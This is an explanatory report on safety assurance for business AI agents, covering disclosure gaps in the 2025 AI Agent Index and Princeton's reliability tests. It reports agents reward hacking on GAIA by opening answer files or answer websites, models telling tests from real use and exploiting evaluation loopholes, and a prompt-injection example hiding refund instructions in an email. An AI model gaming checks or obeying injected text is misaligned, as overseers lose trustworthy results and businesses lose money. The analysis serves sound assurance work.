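# The gap between AI capability and safety assurance in business use

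## How AI products reach businesses and what safety assurance means

Companies use artificial intelligence mostly through products that run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Some of these products only answer questions, while others are AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and can use software tools to take actions such as changing a customer record or sending a payment. Before granting such access, a company has reason to ask for safety assurance, which is evidence and argument, open to checking, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is an open question whether that evidence has kept up with what the systems can do and what companies let them do.

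Business use of AI is growing, but estimates vary widely by source. In McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms whether they used any AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Ramp, which runs a spending platform, found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its sample paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares such figures and warns against averaging them, since a manager's answer, a payment and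 a fortnight's use are different things. None of these figures measures how much access a company has given its AI system, which matters more for safety than whether the company has one.

### The layers of a business AI product

Take a retailer that puts an agent on its customer-service inbox. The agent reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds.

A customer emails a retailer to say that a kettle arrived broken. The scaffold, which is the software that gives the model instructions, memory, tools and limits, sends the foundation model the email, the retailer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. If the model's reply is a request to look up order 5127, the scaffold runs the lookup in the retailer's order system and calls the model again with the result added. The next reply may be a request to refund $38. The model only produces text, so the scaffold or the payment system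 behind it either carries out the refund or blocks it. A rule might, for example, send any refund above $100 to a member of staff.

Several organisations are involved. The model developer trains the model, the product developer writes the scaffold, and the retailer is the deployer, the organisation that configures and uses the product.

| Layer | In the refund agent | Who controls it | Who can test it |
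|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Produces the replies and the tool requests | Model developer | The model developer in full; customers and researchers by sending it prompts |
| Scaffold | Assembles each prompt, runs tool requests, applies guardrails (technical limits on what the system may receive, say or do) | Product developer | The product developer in full; the retailer mostly from the outside |
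| Tools and permissions | Order lookup, refund function, and the credentials behind them | Product developer builds the connections; retailer grants the access | The retailer, ideally on a copy of its own systems |
| Deployer's configuration | Refund policy, the $100 limit, the choice of who approves exceptions | Retailer | The retailer, and anyone it invites in |

These divisions are less clear in real products. A model developer may also sell the finished agent, and a retailer with good engineers may write its own scaffold. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, classed 13 of them as enterprise workflow agents. These are business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow Agent, on which a customer typically assembles an agent from ready-made steps. The index included only products that worked with minimal configuration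 and no software engineering expertise. The person who sets the refund limit may therefore be a customer-service manager who has never had to think about what a set of credentials allows.

Nearly all of the 30 agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A weakness in one model family can therefore appear in many products at once, and one careful test of a model is useful to many buyers. Such a test cannot settle who is accountable for the whole system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of data on the field, describes the ownership of AI systems as poorly defined, with no agreement on whether the companies that develop a system or the customers that buy it should be accountable. In the refund example, only the retailer can see its own permissions and policy, but it is also likely to know the least about the model.

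### Capability, reliability, security and safety

Capability is what a system can accomplish, and testers usually express it as a success rate on a set of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, converts such rates into a length of time. Staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that duration. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

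That time horizon has grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon on software tasks of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's latest update that by November 2026 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Long horizons are hard to measure, though. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had to guess how long many of them would take a person. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes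 capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Benchmark tasks also differ from office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from internal use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Answering an angry email about a parcel that may or may not have arrived is closer to this messier work.

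A horizon at 50% success means the system fails half the time, which is too often for a retailer's refund desk. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Imagine two refund agents that each handle 95 emails in 100 correctly. One always fails on orders paid for partly with a gift card, so the retailer sends those to staff and has little else to worry about. The other fails with no pattern, and approves a request on Monday that it refuses on Tuesday. Their capability scores are identical, but the first is more predictable. Usage of the term varies. Stanford HAI groups reliability with validity and defines the category largely by whether a system reaches an acceptable level of performance, a broader definition that would not distinguish the two agents.

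Security is how well a system resists deliberate misuse. For an agent that reads email, the obvious danger is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads. A fraudster might email a complaint about a kettle and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to refund the last ten orders to a new card. Averages mislead here because a fraudster keeps looking for an email that works, whereas honest customers send a fair sample of ordinary problems. Suppose the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the forbidden result, is 1%. If each attempt is independent, a fraudster who sends 300 such emails has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

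Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under standard use on AILuminate, a public benchmark that tests whether models give harmful answers. Stanford HAI reports that safety performance dropped for every model tested when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions. The result does not carry over directly to the refund agent, because a jailbreak comes from the user and a prompt injection comes from a third party's text. It still gives buyers reason to ask which conditions a good score covers.

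Safety, the broadest of these terms, concerns whether the system causes unacceptable harm in use, with or without an attacker. A capable, consistent and well-defended agent can still be unsafe. If the retailer loads a badly drafted refund policy that denies customers money they are legally owed, the agent may apply it without error to thousands of people. At the other extreme, an agent that passes every request to a human can lose the retailer very little money but saves very little work. Stanford HAI cites research in which improving safety reduced accuracy, and notes that no framework exists for weighing one against the other, so the retailer has to decide how much performance to give up for safety.

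Safety assurance goes beyond making a system safe, because a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it. For the refund agent, the claim would have to be that this version of the product, on this model, with read-only access to orders and a $100 cap on refunds, will keep wrongful payments below a stated sum each month and will not send one customer's details to another. The evidence might include results on the retailer's own past emails, results on hostile emails, and logs from a trial in which staff approved every refund. Someone other than the seller should be able to check it. If the retailer later raises the cap to $1,000, the old evidence no longer covers the new use, even though the model is unchanged.

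### What a test of the model leaves out

Model developers test their models before release and often publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Suppose a system card reports that a model ignored 99% of injected instructions, and two retailers buy refund agents that run on that model. The first retailer caps each refund at $100 and pays only to the card used for the order, while the second sets no cap and lets the agent pay to any card. The system card figure is the same for both, but each successful attack costs the first retailer at most $100 and the fraudster collects nothing, while the second retailer could lose whatever its payment account allows. Staufer and colleagues make a related distinction between chatbots, which often cause harm when a person acts on their output, and agents, which can cause harm directly. The severity of the harm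 depends largely on the agent's permissions, which a test of the model alone does not include.

The 99% figure may not hold in the shop either, because the developer measured it with particular tools, instructions and attacks, and all of these will differ in the retailer's scaffold. The scaffold may strip hidden text out of emails before the model receives them, which would help, or it may make the emails hard to tell apart from the retailer's own instructions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also calls capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, such as recovering from a basic error in a long workflow. A high score on difficult problems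 is therefore weak evidence that a system will handle routine ones.

A poor result on a model test does not necessarily make the product unsafe. A model that is easy to fool may be acceptable in an agent that can only draft replies for staff to send. Model tests are still useful because they give some indication of how often things will go wrong, and few retailers could run them at the scale a model developer can. But the whole system needs assurance, and it changes whenever the product developer swaps in a newer model or the retailer connects another tool.

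### Three meanings of "the gap"

People who say that safety assurance lags behind AI capability may mean that public evidence is missing, that safety-related behaviour improves more slowly than capability, or that controls do not match the access a company has granted. Each claim needs a different kind of proof.

A researcher establishes that public evidence is missing by going through what developers have published about a product and recording which tests come with results. Staufer and colleagues did this using public material and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. They entered "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that a thing did not exist. If the maker of the retailer's refund agent has published no test against prompt injection, the retailer lacks assurance, even though the maker may have run such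 a test and kept the results private.

To test whether consistency or resistance to attack improves more slowly than average success, testers would run successive models through the same tasks in the same scaffold and plot the measures together over time. But comparing each measure with the level that the intended use requires is more useful than comparing their rates of improvement. For example, a refund agent's accuracy might rise from 80% to 95% while its attack success rate falls from 20% to 5%. Both measures have moved by 15 points, and both kinds of failure have dropped by three quarters, so neither has improved more slowly. Yet a retailer might accept ordinary mistakes on 5% of emails but could not accept 5% of fraud attempts succeeding.

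Whether an AI agent's controls match its access has to be judged for each deployment. This requires an inventory of what the agent's credentials permit, what its job needs, and which limits, approval steps and backups were switched on. A refund agent whose credentials also let it delete customer records has more access than its job needs, even if it has never deleted one. Companies hold these inventories, and outsiders mostly learn of them from audits or after something has gone wrong, so the known cases are skewed towards failures. Incident totals do not correct this bias. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Worse controls could cause such a rise, but so could wider use or more diligent reporting, and the database leans towards English-language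 media and prominent cases. The totals also cannot give an incident rate without a count of deployments.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently. A developer might publish nothing about an agent that it has tested well and that the retailer has sensibly restricted. Another might publish a thorough system card for an agent that a careless customer then connects to its payment account without a spending cap. Missing publication is the easiest claim for an outsider to check, because it mostly requires reading the developers' own documents.

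## What developers of 30 AI agents disclose about safety testing

Most developers of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index described what their agents do but said far less about how they had checked that the agents do it safely. For the Index (published in February 2026 and revised in May), Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent, eight of them about safety. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other entries (about 8%).

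### How the researchers compiled the Index

The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their web-research modes, to name significant agents, which produced 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a high-level goal, change things in other software and handle vague instructions. It also needed some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming and general-purpose. That last condition ruled out products that only write code or analyse legal documents, so the Index leaves out many of the specialised tools that companies buy.

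Seven of the paper's authors filled in the entries. Each handled certain fields for all 30 products, so that one person applied the same standard to every product, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They used public material available on 31 December 2025 and sometimes opened an account to look at an interface, but they did not test the agents.

The companies had from 12 December to 11 January to correct a draft. Only 23% replied, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. A developer that had published a safety evaluation could easily have sent a link, so the lack of replies is some evidence that the draft's blank entries are correct. The evidence is weak because the response period included Christmas and an email from academics may never have reached anyone who knew the answer.

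### Which safety information was missing

The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. They found no information about third-party testing, meaning testing by an organisation that neither makes nor sells the system, for 23 agents. They list such testing for only three products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The other four agents are in neither group. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks.

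Only four of the 30 agents had a system card that covered the agent itself and not just its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One passage of the paper, however, counts two. The AI Agent Index website compares the four with the 13 agents it places at the frontier of autonomy. People are least likely to catch mistakes made by agents in that group, yet nine of the 13 had no published safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour.

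The 56% figure is cruder than these counts because the eight safety fields cover different kinds of information. They include guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), internal results and outside tests, but also benchmark scores and known incidents. A blank under "incidents" may only mean that no incident has become public. A filled field can also make a product look better tested than it is. Claude Code was the only product with an entry in all eight fields, but four of its entries point to the system card for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. The card's section on the misuse of agents is useful evidence, but it falls short of a full test of Claude Code's own permission prompts and file restrictions.

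Business products did worst.

| Type of agent | Products | Safety entries | Entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 104 | 69 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 12 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 (56%) |

Part of the difference comes from who makes the products. Seven of the 12 chat agents in the AI Agent Index belong to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which already publish system cards for their models, compared with only two of the 13 enterprise platforms. The rest of the difference arises because makers of enterprise platforms tend to offer guardrails as optional modules and leave customers to switch them on. Seven of the 13 platforms describe such options but no sandboxing or containment. An agent built on one of these platforms often runs whenever an email arrives or a database record changes, with no person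 involved in the task.

### Certificates in place of test results

Enterprise developers do publish which compliance standards they meet. Staufer and colleagues found at least one such standard for 25 of the 30 agents. Two common ones are SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls over security and data, and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. The researchers conclude that enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security.

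A company can hold both certificates without anyone having tried to trick its agent into paying a false refund. The Index therefore doesn't count general compliance audits as third-party testing. If it did, many of those 23 agents would have counted as tested. This rule is right for a buyer who wants to know how the agent behaves, but too strict for one who mainly wants to know whether the vendor protects customer data.

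### HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships, and its Breeze Agents let businesses build agents from templates. According to HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page, one of them resolves customer-support tickets, which makes it similar to the refund agent described earlier. HubSpot requires human approval for actions by default, but customers can change that, and agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent once it is running.

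OpenAI supplies the models, and HubSpot provides the templates, the connections and the software that selects among the models. The customer writes the instructions, supplies the data and decides what the agent may access or change. HubSpot cannot foresee every workflow customers will invent, so its own tests may not apply to a particular customer's use. The customer can try the agent on last month's tickets, but if it mishandles one in ten, the customer has no good way to tell whether the model, the template or the customer's own instructions are at fault. Neither company sees the whole system, and each has some excuse for thinking the other is responsible for testing it.

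HubSpot discloses some safety measures. It uses PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools for language models. It also hired a firm called PacketLabs for a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system, but it has published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot lists its security controls and matches them to guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and OWASP, a software-security foundation. For example, its *Content Generation* page includes a rule that the model provider retains no data and a ban on using customer data to train other companies' models. Breeze agents also act mostly on a company's internal records, which limits how far a mistake can spread. These measures should reassure a buyer who is worried about leaks, but they don't show how often the agent does the wrong thing.

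G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports an outside test of the agent, with four runs through 50 customer-service tasks on G2, a site that reviews business software. On average the agent passed 18.5 of the 50 tasks, and a language model acting as judge scored its compliance with policy at 69%. The tasks are one commercial site's own and include no attacks, so the results should not decide a purchase by themselves. Still, a retailer deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds would learn more from those two numbers than from a SOC 2 report.

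### What model developers publish

A buyer who finds nothing about an agent's safety testing can consult the documents of the company that trained the model. These are fuller but hard to compare. Stanford HAI looked at what developers had reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks. The responsible-AI benchmarks cover areas such as bias, factual accuracy and resistance to misuse. Out of 63 possible results in each category, developers had reported 36 for capability and five for responsible AI, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5.

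The developers do run internal safety tests, as Stanford HAI points out, but they seldom disclose results on a shared set of benchmarks. This is partly because some properties are hard to measure consistently across uses. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool, for example, may be useless in a clinic. That difficulty does less to excuse the lack of shared results on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, because testers can measure resistance to them in much the same way for any model. For now, buyers can rank models by their ability to fix software bugs but have much less information for ranking them by resistance to jailbreaks.

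Model developers also score poorly on broader measures of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators that range from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new indicators and made several others stricter. Only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Four companies were also new to the index, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

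A good part of the 17-point fall comes from changes in the method and in the companies covered. Some of it is real, since Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy used for its flagship model. They also found that developers often described their safety testing methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that only some gave outside evaluators access before release.

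The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Enterprise platforms did poorly in the AI Agent Index, but the two projects measure different things. Business-focused developers lead by the most on disclosing the data and computing power that go into a model. A company can be open about its training data without publishing any tests of the agent it sells.

Model developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Within risk treatment, which covers safeguards, the weakest area was "assurance processes", with a median of 6%. The term has a narrower meaning there than in most business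 use, covering measures against a model escaping human control but not against errors such as a wrongly paid refund.

Another of their findings, more directly relevant to ordinary deployments, is that no company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without such a threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether a test result was good enough to justify a release. But Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they scored written commitments, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. Anthropic, which scored highest, issued a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

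### Tests that developers keep to themselves

All these counts may understate testing, because a company can test its product thoroughly and publish nothing. Some companies clearly do more than the Index can capture. Salesforce makes Agentforce, one of the 13 enterprise platforms. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report to the OECD, counts 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, by September 2024. Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* describes manual and partly automated red-teaming before release.

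The objection is factually correct but doesn't help the buyer much. Salesforce's 21 exercises covered its whole range of generative AI models and applications, so the total doesn't show an Agentforce customer which attacks the testers tried on that product or how many still worked afterwards. The company also reports cutting toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in a marketing feature. Whether that is a good result depends on how often the feature produced such outputs before.

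Companies have some good reasons to disclose little. A detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, and Stelling and colleagues accept that precise public commitments can expose a company to legal liability. A vendor may also show its results to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, which gives them some assurance. A small retailer without their bargaining power must rely on the vendor's word, as must everyone whose data the agent handles.

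The AI Agent Index is good evidence that, at the end of 2025, the public could find little information about how developers had tested these 30 products. It is not evidence that the products were unsafe, or that enterprise agents were more dangerous than chat agents. An undocumented agent that can only update a sales database may well do less harm than a thoroughly documented one with free access to a computer.

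The Index also cannot show whether disclosure is getting worse, because the 2024 edition covered 67 agents under looser criteria and only nine of the 45 fields carried over unchanged. The website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest in July 2026, so its counts miss any system cards published in 2026.

Staufer and colleagues want evaluations that test an agent with its tools in use, and system cards written for the agent. A platform such as Breeze could do this for its own standard templates, though not for every customer's design. It would need to report the model version, the permissions it granted, the attacks it tried and the share that succeeded. A customer could then run the same tests on its own configuration and compare the results.

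## How agent reliability has moved compared with accuracy

It takes repeated tests of successive models, not developers' documents, to settle whether agents become more dependable as they become more capable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests, run at Princeton University on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The paper found that accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. But its reliability score averages several quite different measurements, some of which improved a lot.

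### How the Princeton team tested the models

The team used two existing benchmarks. One, GAIA, tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The team used 165 of these questions, ranging from simple lookups to tasks that combine several tools. Each question has one correct answer, so a computer can mark the responses.

The other benchmark, τ-bench, is much closer to the work of the refund agent described earlier. It simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks with a simulated customer and can change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26. On those tasks, agents looked more accurate and better at judging whether they were right, since a wrong answer key makes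 a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

Within each benchmark, every model ran in the same scaffold. The team ran each task five times under identical conditions, with the models' randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. They then varied the conditions, using GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". In other runs, they made tools fail with 20% probability or changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. A separate language model read the records of the runs and flagged broken rules.

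### Consistency, and the arithmetic of repeated success

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it gets the same task again. The part that matters most to a customer is the outcome, which the team scored as follows:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task has p = 1 and scores 1. If it succeeds in four, p = 0.8 and the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If it succeeds in three, the score is 0.04.

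The formula therefore distinguishes predictable failure from erratic failure, as in the earlier example of two equally accurate refund agents. An agent with 80% accuracy scores 1 if it always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, but 0.36 if it succeeds in four out of five attempts at each task.

The paper's first version calculated consistency incorrectly. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, the old formula overstated the variation between runs, so any task with mixed results scored below zero and the software raised the score to zero. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 when it should have scored 0.36. The revised paper uses the corrected formula, but consistency scores quoted from the first version are too low.

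The formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that fails all five times, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, answered only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the highest of all 15 agents in *Benchmark*, the GAIA page of Princeton University's dashboard.

A high success rate can still be too low for repeated work. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. It would need a success rate of about 98.7% to have a 90% chance of eight straight successes. The result can be quite different if the runs are not independent. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found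 a substantial gap in every model between the tasks it could solve at least once and the tasks it solved every time.

The consistency score measures whether an agent reaches the same outcome, takes similar steps, and uses similar amounts of time and money each time it runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

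### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The team divided accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when customers phrase their requests differently scores 0.75.

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and it has two components, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong, and a score of 0.5 is roughly no better than chance. A retailer could use an agent with good discrimination but poor calibration by letting it act on the half of cases where it is most confident and sending the rest to staff. The team's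 overall predictability score, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it rewards both components.

The study defines safety narrowly, combining how often an agent breaks a rule, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before changing a booking, with how serious the breaches are. The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a breach times the average severity weight, which is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a medium breach in 10% of runs therefore scores 0.95, which looks excellent. Because averaging in such high scores can hide rare disasters, the team left safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, which testers have to examine separately.

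### What improved and what did not

The table compares Claude 3 Haiku with two OpenAI models. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA figures come from the dashboard's GAIA page.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
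| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench: discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench: runs with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| τ-bench: overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

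Whether reliability "rose little" depends partly on how it is measured. Even the weakest model scores about 0.7 on reliability, which leaves much less room for improvement than there is in accuracy. A fairer comparison is how much the shortfall from a perfect score has shrunk. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's shortfall is about 74% smaller than Haiku's in accuracy and 63% smaller in reliability, so reliability lags modestly. On GAIA, the figures are 57% and 32%. Rabanser and colleagues likewise describe moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, and suggest that structured work may make consistent behaviour easier. That would favour using agents for structured tasks such as refunds over open-ended research.

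Consistency has lagged accuracy most clearly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while outcome consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.60. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always pick the same one. Still, a flat consistency score can hide progress. Haiku and GPT-5.5 have similar consistency scores on τ-bench, but much of Haiku's score came from failing the same tasks every time.

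Calibration improved more than any other component of reliability, but some of that gain follows automatically from higher accuracy. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task is badly calibrated when it succeeds 20% of the time and well calibrated at 85%, even if it has learned nothing about its own limits. Discrimination is a better test of whether it knows those limits, because it measures whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it barely changed on GAIA and got worse for some of the newest models. A business that plans to let an agent handle the cases it is sure about and refer the rest should check discrimination first.

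Most models were robust to failing tools and reshuffled data, but oddly, many still did worse when only the wording of the instruction changed. The newest models handled rewording modestly better, and GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy from it on τ-bench.

Recent models also broke far fewer rules. Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, but the difference was a single run, which is too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.5's violations still had an average severity of 0.6, somewhat worse than medium. Across all the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

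Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained for calibration and safety, and that consistency lags because it is either harder to improve or not yet a target. The researchers cannot confirm this because the developers keep their training methods secret.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. So one might expect reliability to improve without separate work as models improve. The dashboard offers some support for this, since the six most accurate of the 15 agents are also the six most reliable.

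Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for perfectly accurate agents but think it is weak for the rest, because agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their GAIA results support this. An agent with 25.7% accuracy has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as one with 76.2%, and even among the top six, the most reliable agent is only the fourth most accurate. They also expect models to stay well short of perfect accuracy for the foreseeable future because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

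That last point is weaker for businesses than for researchers. A retailer's refund desk does not get harder to run as models improve, so capability may eventually be enough for a narrow, stable job. It does not seem to be enough yet. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a best score of 92.4%, even though the test doesn't require models to operate a refund system.

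The reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its drafts, but the paper describes it as unacceptable as an autonomous system. It suggests that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to live use. A retailer could test consistency at little expense by running a hundred old emails through its agent five times each and counting how many get different decisions.

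### Limits of the study, and newer models

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what businesses ask of agents, and the 26 airline tasks are a very small sample. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, and a different one might produce another pattern of failures. A language model judged the rule-breaking and may have made mistakes. According to the paper, setting randomness to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

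The paper describes five runs per task, but the τ-bench accuracy figures for the three models in the table fit 78 runs each, or three per task. Using fewer runs raises an inconsistent agent's score for outcome consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

GAIA had a different problem in that some agents could access the answers. The file that held each question also held its solution, and agents with access to the folder could open it. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The Princeton team fixed these leaks for the final version. They also found faults that had held agents back, including one that made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Both kinds of fault distort comparisons of accuracy and reliability, and they had gone unnoticed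 in a benchmark widely used by researchers.

In late November 2026 the dashboard still had no model newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it cannot show whether the lag has persisted in the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. ShellBench, which the foundation behind the OpenClaw agent software released that month, is more current but does not give a trend. It consists of 100 everyday tasks with short requests and realistic clutter, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that agents on leading models failed to complete about four tasks in ten. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) covers 53,100 runs across 12 models, with GPT-6 Astra in first place, and reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts and continuing problems with consistency. These results suggest that reliability remains a problem in newer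 models, but they cannot be compared directly with the Princeton figures because the tasks and scoring differ.

### How often agents cheat

An agent that looks up GAIA's answers online is reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task as intended. This is a problem for assurance because cheating can raise an agent's accuracy score. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests.

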